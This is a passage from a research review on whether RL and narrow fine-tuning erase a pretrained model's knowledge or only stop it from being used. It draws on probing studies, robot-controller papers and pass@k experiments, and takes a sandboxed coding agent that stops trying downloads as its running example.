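- Cycle-free walks were also random but never returned to a state they had already visited.

Each copy saw the same number of plans, about 22,000 for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics. The optimal plans covered only 500 different goals in Blocksworld and 320 in Logistics, while the walks came from collections with about 1,000 and 3,000. All the copies reached the goal in 97% to 100% of 166 new problems of a familiar size. A small network trained from scratch on the same data never came close to this, so pretraining seems to have provided something that the puzzle data could not.

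Emami and colleagues tested what the copies represented by stopping each plan at a random step and appending each possible next action in turn, valid or not. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the appended action was valid. For all three kinds of training plan, probes on the middle and upper layers scored close to 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed valid actions and false alarms.

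The models' own outputs were very different. The researchers checked how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. They also trained the Blocksworld models on puzzles with 3 to 5 blocks and tested them on puzzles with 6 to 10.

| Training plans | All valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | All valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks | Plans with no invalid action, 8 blocks |
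|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Cycle-free walks | 36% | 33% | 53% | 6% | 14% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% | 14% | 23% |

Emami and colleagues conclude that broader coverage generally helps a model recover the world's rules. The comparison of random walks with optimal plans in the first two columns supports this. But the models trained on cycle-free walks, which the researchers designed to explore more of the puzzle than plain random walks do, ranked actions much worse. On larger puzzles, the models trained on plain random walks kept making valid moves but never reached a goal. The models trained on optimal plans did about as well on these puzzles as those trained on cycle-free walks, and results varied widely between training runs.

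### Valid actions that a model avoids

The gap between the two kinds of walk probably comes from the actions that the cycle-free walks leave out, as Emami and colleagues suggest. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table and the arm picks up A. The arm can then stack A on B, stack A on C, or put A back on the table. Putting A back would recreate the starting state, so a cycle-free walk never includes that action at this point. Training on such walks therefore doesn't teach a model to give the action a high probability here, although the same command appears in other situations.

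With three blocks there are 18 possible commands, 15 of them invalid in this position. A model fails the ranking test if even one invalid command gets a higher probability than putting A back, so a low score can come from a few valid actions that the model ranks too low. The test can also be too easy when the blocks form a single tower, because only one action is then valid. Some of the 9% for optimal plans may come from such positions.

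This is similar to the coding agent that stops trying to download files. Narrow experience changed the model's policy a lot but had little visible effect on its representation of which actions are valid. When the training data never includes an action in a certain situation, the model is unlikely to take it there, yet a simple probe can still recover that the action is valid. The probes also kept most of their accuracy on the larger puzzles, even for the models whose ranking of actions had collapsed.

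The probes read the activations after the model had processed the proposed action. They show that the network represents whether a written command makes sense, but not that it evaluates the command when choosing what to do. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the representation, so they cannot tell whether it contributes to planning. They also report no probe of the original Gemma model, so the distinction between valid and invalid actions may have come from either fine-tuning or pretraining.

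In the models trained on random walks, probes for individual facts about the puzzle predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty, but were poor at predicting which block was on which. The researchers note that the poor predictions may be partly a problem with the probes, which had few positive examples to learn from because any given block is rarely on any other given block.

Models can also fail to use representations that they form from the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that such representations may not be available for later predictions. It reports that a few worked examples lead models to use them. If the same holds for an agent, some demonstrations of successful downloads might restore the behaviour without retraining.

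### Facts the goal depends on

An agent can often succeed with a small part of the information available to it. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) cut a fixed agent's input by up to 71% in a simulated household with almost no loss of success. Fine-tuning might therefore teach a model to represent only what its task needs.

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tested this by sorting facts by their use. The most general category keeps everything needed to predict the effects of actions and the reward, much like bisimulation. A coarser category keeps only the long-term value of each action, and the coarsest keeps only what identifies the best next action. In the paper's example, a list of the objects in each box can be used to answer many kinds of question, but a count of them can only be used to answer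 questions about counting.

Li, Cao and Cheung used a puzzle with a row of containers that hold objects. The agent has to reach a described arrangement by moving left or right, picking up an object or putting one down. They compared models that saw two worked examples in the prompt with copies fine-tuned on 10,000 solved puzzles. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters solved 3% of puzzles when prompted and 88% after fine-tuning.

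They then trained small nonlinear probes on the activations the model uses to predict its next action. The table gives the recovery rate, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. If guessing is right 60% of the time and a probe is right 80% of the time, the recovery rate is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 50%.

| Fact | Llama 2, prompted | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Phi-3, prompted | Phi-3, fine-tuned |
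|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | 17 | 98 | 76 | 98 |
| Direction of the next object to handle | 18 | 92 | 60 | 89 |
| Which object to handle next | 12 | 80 | 37 | 76 |
| Which container each object is in | 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Names of the containers | 21 | 18 | 40 | 23 |

Fine-tuning greatly strengthened the representation of facts that guide the next action. Before training, probes recovered the locations of all the objects poorly, and fine-tuning hardly changed this. The clearest loss was in Phi-3's representation of the containers' names, which are irrelevant to both the goal and the effects of actions.

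Even after that loss, the information may still be present elsewhere in the network. In the fine-tuned Llama 2, Li, Cao and Cheung also read activations at the places where the prompt mentions an object or a container. From these alone, probes recovered the objects' locations at a rate of 96% and the containers' names at 100%. The model had the information but did not carry it to the point where it chose an action. A probe for knowledge of the internet could likewise miss what a coding agent knows if it read the agent's activations only as the agent wrote its next command.

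In a smaller experiment, Li, Cao and Cheung came unusually close to varying the action set. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on the original puzzle, where an object's colour is a distraction, and another on a version that adds an action for painting objects and sets goals that specify their colours. They probed both copies for whether a nearby object was not a given colour, which determines whether the agent may paint it that colour. The recovery rate was 0 for the first copy and 38 for the second. Neither copy represented the objects' colours in general, with rates of 0 and 2.

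This resembles the corridor robot with and without access to the panel. Colour appeared in the activations behind the model's choices only when the model could change the colour and its goal depended on it. The experiment changed the action and the goal together, so it does not separate their effects, and the theory predicts that the goal matters at least as much as the action. The experiment also compared two copies with different training, rather than removing the paint action from a model that had already learned to use it. The result therefore concerns what a model adds when it gains a useful action, which may differ from what it drops when it loses one.

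Li, Cao and Cheung also broadened the training data for a Llama 3 model by adding random legal moves to the plans. The average recovery rate fell from 31 to 27 for the most general category of facts, and from 88 to 72 for facts that identify the best action. This is consistent with the Blocksworld results, where the benefits of random walks appeared in the probabilities of actions, while probes for valid actions did well on every kind of training data. Random moves did not clearly improve what probes could read in either study.

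The categories also suggest that Othello-GPT may represent the board only because predicting legal moves requires it, since the legal moves reveal most of the board. An agent doing a task in a container has much less reason to track the outside world.

### Learning to predict the effects of actions

RL for coding agents does not usually reward them for predicting the container's output. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compared RL on this kind of prediction with imitation of the recorded results, and also reports how well the models then acted. It used Qwen2.5-7B for the household tasks and Qwen3-8B for the customer-service tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

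| Training | Household | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Imitating recorded observations | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RL on predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RL on the tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Imitating observations, then RL on the tasks | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RL on predictions, then RL on the tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RL on predictions made the models better at acting, although completing a task earned no reward. The share of invalid or unproductive actions fell from 59% to 39% in household tasks, and the share of invalid tool calls fell from 25% to 9% in customer-service tasks. A control with the same data and amount of training, but rewarded only for the format of its predictions, completed 15.1% of household tasks and 32.2% of customer-service tasks, barely more than the untrained models. The gains therefore came from learning what actions do and using that knowledge to act.

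This transfer depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B gained little from the same training on the harder customer-service tasks, while Qwen3-8B and a larger Qwen3 model improved substantially. A weak model can apparently learn to predict its environment better without getting better at acting in it.

The copy trained to imitate observations suggests that a model can perform badly without lacking the relevant knowledge. It completed only 2.8% of household tasks at first, but 80.4% after RL on them, almost as many as a model that had never gone through the imitation stage. Much of its apparent loss of ability was probably a temporary loss of the habit of acting, though that much RL could also have retaught it some skills.

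*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* studies the same relationship in a simpler setting. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to solve Rubik's Cubes. The standard network was given the colours of a scrambled cube and learned to write the shortest solution. A second learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves before learning to solve cubes. A third learned both tasks at the same time. The researchers then trained all three with RL, rewarding each solved cube.

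Probes could read the state of the cube more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict it. The researchers also replaced a network's representation of its cube with one of a different cube. The networks trained on prediction were more likely to choose a good move for the substituted cube, so they relied more on the representation. On the standard 3-by-3-by-3 cube, RL raised the accuracy of the three networks from 14.7% to 16.9%, from 23.5% to 27.9% and from 25.7% to 29.6%.

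The third network did best, although its data included no random moves. It outperformed the standard network because it had to predict the state along the same optimal solutions. What a network is trained to predict can therefore matter independently of how many situations its data covers.

Gupta and colleagues next kept RL brief and fixed, and varied only the amount of prediction training. On the smaller 2-by-2-by-2 cube, a network with no prediction training solved 0.01% of cubes, and it did no better after RL because there were almost no successes to reinforce. The network with the most prediction training solved 12.9% before RL and 37.7% after.

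Across 41 networks, probe accuracy correlated with improvement from RL at 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger. Leaving out the networks with the least accurate probes raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. More prediction training also means more training overall, so the correlation does not prove that the representation caused the gains. When a fixed amount of data was split between prediction and solving, the best share for prediction in the longest runs was about an eighth.

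These networks had no pretraining on text, but the result suggests why RL might preserve useful knowledge. A model that already understands its environment gets more reward during RL, and the updates reinforce behaviour that uses that understanding. This does not protect knowledge that never helps in the container, such as how to find a working download server.

### Why chat models predict text worse

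The main evidence against the view that training for action leaves knowledge intact comes from an older study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024). It compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open pretrained models, with chat versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer.

Li, Shi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is exp(−average ln p), where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, new BBC articles and, more surprisingly, conversations with chat assistants. The researchers conclude that the models partly lost their ability to model the world, by which they mean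 predicting how arbitrary documents continue.

Higher perplexity alone does not show that a model has lost knowledge. Suppose four words follow a phrase with true frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a perplexity of about 3.6. If training makes the model overconfident, raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003. Perplexity rises to about 5.9, but the model still ranks the words correctly, and taking the fourth root of each probability and rescaling recovers the original values.

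The RLHF models were very confident about text they had written. They gave their most likely next token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to the same question, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of them on average. But on text written by people, the RLHF models gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so simple overconfidence does not explain why they predicted that text worse.

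Li, Shi and colleagues also checked the ranking of words directly by having each model predict the last word of passages from stories. They counted how many wrong candidates each model ranked above the right one, which depends only on the order of the candidates and not on their exact probabilities.

| Llama 2 model | Last word correct | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
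| 7 billion parameters, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

A uniform sharpening of the probabilities cannot fully explain the change in ranking, since it would leave the ranking unchanged. A change in policy could still explain it, because a model that has learned to prefer certain kinds of continuation will rank others lower, whatever it represents about the story. For example, the Blocksworld models trained on optimal plans ranked invalid actions above valid ones, even though their activations distinguished the two almost perfectly.

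The retraining experiment is harder to dismiss. Li, Shi and colleagues continued training both the base and RLHF models on text from each collection, and the RLHF models remained worse. Because the base models received the same training, the remaining gap shows only that the RLHF models did not catch up within that amount of practice. Still, a little practice might have been expected to restore the original ability if it had been intact but unused. The researchers claim only that the ability is not trivial to recover, and say that fully settling whether the change is superficial is beyond their study.

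Perplexity also averages over every token, and much of the uncertainty in ordinary text concerns wording. A model may become worse at predicting how a journalist will phrase a sentence without losing any information about the events it describes. The later comparison by Du, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and its chat version stored facts in nearly the same places. The two results are compatible if chat training mainly worsened the model's predictions of how people write.

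The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of RL, because chat models of that period usually went through supervised fine-tuning first, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that imitation tends to cause more forgetting than RL. Testing the model after each stage would show where its predictions got worse. For the container, such a test would need text about networks and servers, with separate scores for wording and factual content.

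Li, Shi and colleagues suspect a deeper trade-off between acting and predicting, because an agent carrying out a long plan benefits from making its own future behaviour predictable, while a model of text has to allow for everything a writer might do next. They suggest combining two models, one to predict and one to act. The conflict is not general, since in the household and customer-service results a single model acted better after learning to predict the consequences of its actions. But that model learned to predict only the environment it worked in, and a coding agent could learn to predict its container very well while becoming worse at predicting text about the outside world.

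## Vision-language models retrained to control robots

A vision-language model reads images and text and replies in text. After developers retrain one to control a robot, it usually outputs only movements, whereas a coding agent trained in a container can still write any text. These robot controllers provide the strongest evidence that training on a narrow set of outputs can damage a pretrained model's representations. But researchers have often measured the damage by what the robot does, which makes it hard to tell whether the model has lost knowledge or isn't using it.

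### From answering questions to moving an arm

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. In one, the model writes actions as tokens. Developers divide the range of each number in an action into bins and give each bin its own token. A plan of 50 steps with seven numbers per step then takes 350 tokens. Newer versions compress the sequence, but generating it one token at a time is still slow.

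The other design adds a separate action module with random initial weights. In π0, a controller from the company Physical Intelligence, this module has 300 million parameters and learns to turn noise into precise movements, using the activations of a much larger vision-language model, known as the backbone. Training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ω to give τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1. The module receives this mixture and learns to predict ω − a. If a is 0.4, ω is −0.6 and τ is 0.5, the module receives −0.1 and should output −1. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in a few small steps. π0 can generate actions this way about ten times a second, whereas a comparable token-writing model can do so 1.3 times a second.

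Both designs usually learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the camera images and the instruction. The training loss measures only the actions, so naming an object or answering a question correctly does not lower it. The recordings also tend to repeat the same camera angles, rooms and objects.

### What OpenVLA lost

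*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenVLA-7B, an open controller that outputs actions as tokens, with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model it came from. In its eight tests, a simulated arm had to put a carrot on the board that matched an instruction, such as the board showing a yield sign. The carrot was always where the arm could reliably grasp it, so failures should mostly come from choosing the wrong board.

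The base model cannot move an arm, so the researchers showed it the opening image and asked whether it saw the named board and, if so, whether the board was on the left, in the centre or on the right. The table gives success rates, each with an uncertainty of about two or three percentage points.

| What the boards show | Base model | OpenVLA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69 | 69 |
| Odd or even numbers | 45 | 43 |
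| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 |
| Arrows | 47 | 26 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 |
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 |

The model's score for colour did not fall, while its score for weather icons fell by almost half and its score for public information signs by more than half. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the model kept its knowledge of colour because colour is useful for controlling a robot and appears in robot data, and that it lost knowledge of subjects missing from that data. Similarly, the corridor robot no longer needs to represent the breaker once the panel is shut.

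However, the two columns measure different abilities. If OpenVLA still recognised a yield sign but had never learned to connect the words "yield sign" with a movement, it would choose a board more or less at random. Random choices would succeed about a third of the time if each scene has three boards, as the answer options suggest. Five of OpenVLA's eight scores are at or below that level. Performance on colour may have held up because the robot data gave the model practice in acting on colour. The test therefore shows that OpenVLA cannot act on much of what its base model knew, but not that the knowledge is gone.

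Kachaev and colleagues also compared the attention of OpenVLA and another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, when each was asked about an object in an image. OpenVLA's attention was spread over the background and other objects, while Qwen2.5-VL's was concentrated on the right object. The comparison is only qualitative, and OpenVLA was not built from Qwen2.5-VL.

A second comparison did include the base model. The researchers asked each model whether it saw a cup, a bottle or a knife in a photograph, then made a two-dimensional plot of its activations at the object's name. The three objects formed separate clusters in the base model but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. The researchers call this a collapse of representations but describe the plots as illustrative, because the plotting method distorts distances. A probe might still separate the three groups easily, because the names are different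 input words.

The only numerical measure of internal representations is a linear probe that sorts photographs into 100 categories. Its accuracy was 79.9% with OpenVLA's visual features and 77.5% after further fine-tuning on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. This modest loss does not include any earlier loss from training OpenVLA to control robots.

The researchers then repeated this fine-tuning with an extra term in the loss that kept the model's visual features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model. Probe accuracy rose to 82.1%, and average success with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 53% to 61%. The model also did better on colours and shapes, but better general visual features were not enough to restore its scores for traffic signs (28%) and weather icons (27%).

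### Knowledge that does not reach the arm

Researchers can more easily separate what a controller knows from how it uses that knowledge if the controller can also write text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a controller in *ChatVLA-2* and tested it on a game in which someone writes an equation on a whiteboard and the robot has to pick the card with the answer. The model writes out its reasoning before it moves, so the researchers could score its reading and arithmetic separately from whether it picked the right card.

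Training had two stages. The first mixed robot demonstrations with ordinary images and text. The second froze the vision-language model and trained only the action module. The table shows results on 52 trials with equations that were not in the training data.

| Training | Reading (out of 4) | Arithmetic (out of 2) | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 3.20 | 1.33 | 12 |
| Second stage only | 0.15 | 0.04 | 3 |
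| Both stages | 3.58 | 1.73 | 43 |

After the first stage, the model could usually read the equation and often solve it, but it seldom picked up the right card. The second stage more than tripled its success rate without changing the weights used for reading and arithmetic. Most of the failures after the first stage therefore came from a weak connection between what the model knew and how it moved the arm. Judging the model only by the arm's movements might have led a researcher to underestimate its ability to do arithmetic.

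The near-zero reading score after the second stage alone is harder to interpret, because that stage freezes the vision-language model and so cannot erase its ability to read. The model may have lacked practice writing out its reasoning in the form the game requires.

Success on familiar tasks can hide such problems. DexVLA, an earlier controller that Zhou and colleagues based their design on, succeeded in 12 of 13 trials with familiar equations but only 10 of 52 with new ones. Its reading score on the new equations was 0.21 out of 4.

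Mixing in images and text was not enough on its own in the ChatVLA-2 study. Parts of ChatVLA-2's network have eight interchangeable sets of weights, and the model uses two of them for each input. Ordinary networks given the same training scored below 0.1 on reading, even one with 7 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that movement and general understanding compete for the same weights.

### Damage from a new action module

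In π0, the backbone also learns from the errors of a module that starts with random weights. Suppose the module computes a movement as w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ is a backbone feature for the object named in the instruction and h₂ is an irrelevant feature. The training signal to each feature is proportional to its weight. If the random weights are 0.1 and −0.9, the irrelevant feature gets a signal nine times as strong as the useful one does. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of distorted features predicts this kind of harm when an output layer starts with poor weights.

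Driess and colleagues prevented the action module's errors from changing the backbone. The module still receives the backbone's activations, but training treats them as fixed. The backbone learns about movement by predicting the same actions as tokens. It also trains on image captions, questions about images and the locations of objects.

This improved the robots' ability to follow instructions. In one example, the original π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. Another model, which learned both tokenised and continuous actions but let the module's errors reach the backbone, had trouble following instructions to put particular items in a drawer. The model with the blocked signal learned the same kinds of actions and did better.

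Other comparisons also suggest that the new module contributes to poor instruction following. A version of π0 that outputs only action tokens followed instructions well, although it too had trained only on robot data. A model that produced continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, adding only small input and output layers, also followed instructions well.

Adding captions and other general data largely restored instruction-following, even when the module's errors still reached the backbone. This data was especially important for instructions about objects the robot had never handled. A controller may therefore ignore familiar instructions because of the new module, and fail with unfamiliar objects because its training lacked general data.

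Driess and colleagues infer the damage to the backbone from these behavioural results. In their own tests, they ran ten trials per task for each model. On DROID, a public set of tests with real robots, the new model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the new model was not clearly better.

Freezing the entire backbone protects it completely, but when Driess and colleagues did this, their robots failed every attempt at some tasks. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's visual encoder, which turns images into features, the success rate was 5% or lower in all 13 of their tests. Controlling a robot seems to require some features that ordinary vision-language training does not provide, or at least some adaptation of the existing ones.

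### How the loss develops during fine-tuning

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, measured π0's internal features repeatedly while fine-tuning it on simulated tabletop tasks. They took activations from a middle layer, at the positions where the model computes its actions, and trained small networks to match them with the corresponding instructions. They then tested the small networks on tasks that were not in those networks' training data.

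The match was correct 62.7% of the time before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped sharply early in fine-tuning, recovered partly and then fell again, never returning to its starting level, while success on the training tasks rose almost continuously. The researchers trained new matching networks at every checkpoint, so the drop did not come just from using an old probe on a new encoding. The information could still be present at other positions in the network, as it was in Li, Cao and Cheung's puzzle models.

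Success on altered versions of the tasks rose and fell with the matching accuracy. Across six checkpoints, the rank correlation was 0.943, so the two rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring checkpoints. Six checkpoints from a single training run are weak evidence of causation, since something else that changed during training could have affected both.

Xu and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pulls part of the action features towards the instruction's representation in a separate, frozen model. On a real two-armed robot, average success rose from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks and from 49.5% to 71.0% under changed conditions. For new combinations of familiar objects and destinations, it rose from 30% to 60%.

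Preventing damage to a backbone cannot explain all of this improvement. The method also raised the simulation success rate of GR00T N1.6, another pretrained controller, from 59.7% to 65.3%, although its backbone stayed frozen throughout fine-tuning. Linking movements more closely to the meaning of instructions therefore seems to help even when fine-tuning cannot damage the backbone.

### Partial freezing and mixed-in data

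Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, tested three remedies separately and together. They gave OpenVLA one frozen visual encoder and one trainable one, so that it could learn new features without overwriting the old ones. They replaced its special action tokens with ordinary digits, so that a movement of 0.0312 is written as "0.0312". They also filled half of each training batch with ordinary images and text. The table gives average success on four simulated tasks.

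| Version of OpenVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Original method | 35.0% |
| Frozen and trainable encoders | 55.6% |
| Actions as digits | 50.3% |
| Mixed-in data | 51.1% |
| Both encoders and digits | 69.0% |
| Digits and mixed-in data | 78.2% |
| All three | 78.5% |

Writing actions as digits raised success by 15 points, even though it gave the robot no new movements. Digits and mixed-in general data together added 43 points, compared with 31 for the sum of their separate gains. The general data apparently helps more when the model expresses movements in the same form as the rest of its output.

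The frozen encoder added almost nothing to the other two remedies in familiar scenes, but with new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, it raised success from 73.1% to 76.6%. When the researchers reworded the instruction to pick up a can, the original model fell from 36.7% to 12.1%, while the version with all three remedies fell only from 90.3% to 84.5%. Grover and colleagues also found that their controllers answered ordinary questions about images much better than the original controllers did. That improvement could come from practice with question-and-answer data as well as from preserved knowledge.

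Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, tested similar ideas at an earlier stage of training, when a vision-language model learns from many robots' data before developers adapt it to a particular robot. They froze parts of Qwen3-VL-4B during this stage, then unfroze everything for the final fine-tuning.

| Frozen in the earlier stage | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
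| Nothing | 78.9% | 77.1% |
| Visual encoder | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Visual encoder and lower half of the language model | 82.6% | 80.5% |

The gains are consistent but small, so unrestricted training at this stage harmed later performance only slightly. Adding image captions helped more than adding other kinds of data, but even text-only instructions unrelated to robots improved the result.

Another experiment in *Beyond Data Scaling* suggests that features can become harder to use without disappearing. It trained the backbone with one type of continuous action module, then replaced that module with a new one. When the new module was of the same type, success was 78.8%, compared with 61.7% without the earlier robot training. When it was of a different type, success was 55.1%, compared with 60.5% without that training. The backbone had learned something useful about movement, but apparently in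 a form that suited one type of module. Earlier training with two types of module raised success with the unfamiliar third type to 63.1%. These figures measure task success, so they do not directly show what the backbone represents.

### Which cause matters most

The robot's small set of possible movements cannot explain most of the loss, because every remedy leaves that set unchanged. None of these studies compares two trained controllers that differ only in their available movements, so the small set may still have a smaller effect.

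Lack of practice with outputs other than movements is a plausible cause of the damage. When developers mix captions and questions into the training data, the model keeps producing ordinary language, which partly removes the restriction on its outputs. This remedy also adds more varied images, but images cannot explain why text-only data helps. Text-only data does make the model's input more varied, however, which could also explain the benefit.

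A new module with random weights makes the problem worse in controllers like π0, but the problem can occur without one. OpenVLA writes its actions as tokens and still did badly on traffic signs and weather icons. Narrow training data would better explain why colour recognition survived. It would also explain why mixing in other data helped in all four studies that tried it, though in ChatVLA-2 it did so only alongside a change to the network. Developers can also preserve useful features without adding data, by freezing a copy of them or penalising changes to them.

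Imitation may also cause some of the damage, since the controllers in these experiments all learned from demonstrations. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, a robot controller kept more of its older skills after RL than after imitation. But RL may be hard to use without imitation first, because a vision-language model that has never moved an arm would rarely complete a task by chance and would have little reward to learn from. If RL starts from a controller trained on demonstrations, some of the damage may already be there. A fair test would start both methods from the same controller, use the same tasks and images, and probe for traffic signs as well as colours before and after training.

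Several of these causes are weaker or absent for a coding agent, which keeps its pretrained output layer, learns from its own attempts, and writes text that is far more varied than a robot's movements. But if its developers mix no general material into the RL stage, the agent could still get little practice with subjects that never come up in the container. The robot results suggest that including some ordinary questions about networks and websites in each batch would be an easy safeguard. Training a second copy without those questions would show whether they make a difference.

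## Behavioural tests of knowledge outside the training environment

If an agent that has stopped trying to download files still knows how, a different prompt, a large number of attempts or a little retraining might bring the behaviour back. If the knowledge is gone, new prompts and repeated attempts will fail, and retraining should take about as much training as the original learning did. A success shows that the model has the knowledge, provided the test did not supply it, but a failure may only mean that the researcher did not find the right prompt or make enough attempts.

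### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

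RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45. With 100 attempts per problem, both models almost always solve A, but the base model also has an 87% chance of solving B, while the RL model never solves it. The base model's average is then 0.93, and the RL model's is 0.5.

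*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

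Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They also found that making the RL model's output as random as the base model's helped it only slightly. They conclude that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had but narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

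Results from ProRL, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, seemed to contradict this. The method trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model, which the policy is penalised for diverging from. Liu and colleagues reported that their 1.5-billion-parameter model always solved some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many attempts the base model made.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models again, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL and the base model solved the same 2,388 questions. The base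 model also solved 175 that ProRL missed, and ProRL solved 48 that the base model missed.

Some of those changes are due to chance. A model that succeeds once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail all 8,192 attempts 37% of the time. But chance should produce gains as well as losses, so it is unlikely to explain why losses were more than three times as common.

A solution that a model no longer produces may also have become improbable rather than forgotten. For competition problems that only the base model solved, Wu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity was 1.70 for the base model and 2.12 for ProRL. The difference per token is modest, but over 100 tokens it makes the exact wording about 4 billion times less likely under ProRL. Other wordings could solve the same problem, so the probability of solving it falls by much less,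 but small changes in a policy can evidently make a long solution too improbable to appear in sampling.

### The debate in 2026

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked RL on a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. On this account, RL first widens what the model can do and then makes it more reliable. Even the early widening may draw on abilities the model already had, since *Ring-Zero* describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant in the pretrained model.

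In Du, Tang and colleagues' study of a small mathematics model, the base model could solve all 29 of the problems that RL appeared to have fixed when given 64 attempts at each. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether RL can teach a model to chain together calculations it can already do separately. RL could extend chaining to longer problems if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, which the paper acknowledges is in tension with earlier work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims decisive evidence that RL only sharpens existing abilities, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem in a set of 30.

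Agents that use tools may be different, because they can learn from what the environment returns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100, the RL model 81, and a model trained to imitate expert searches 73. The RL model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that it did. If each of those six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so the claim that RL expanded the model's abilities has little support. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger, because the RL model solved nine questions that the imitating model didn't, and missed only one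 that it did.

Zhai and colleagues also counted the different search sequences each model tried in 64 attempts. The average was 40 for the base model, 46 after RL and 15 after imitation. Without the search tool, the base and RL models each solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems. RL training on search therefore neither narrowed the model's search behaviour nor damaged its mathematical ability, which the training never used, at least over 1,000 steps.

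A researcher could apply the same method to the container by putting the original and trained agents on a connected machine and counting the attempts each needs before its first successful download. The number of attempts matters because an agent that tries a download in 1% of attempts has only a 47% chance of trying at least one in 64 attempts.

### From mathematics and sandboxes to other tasks

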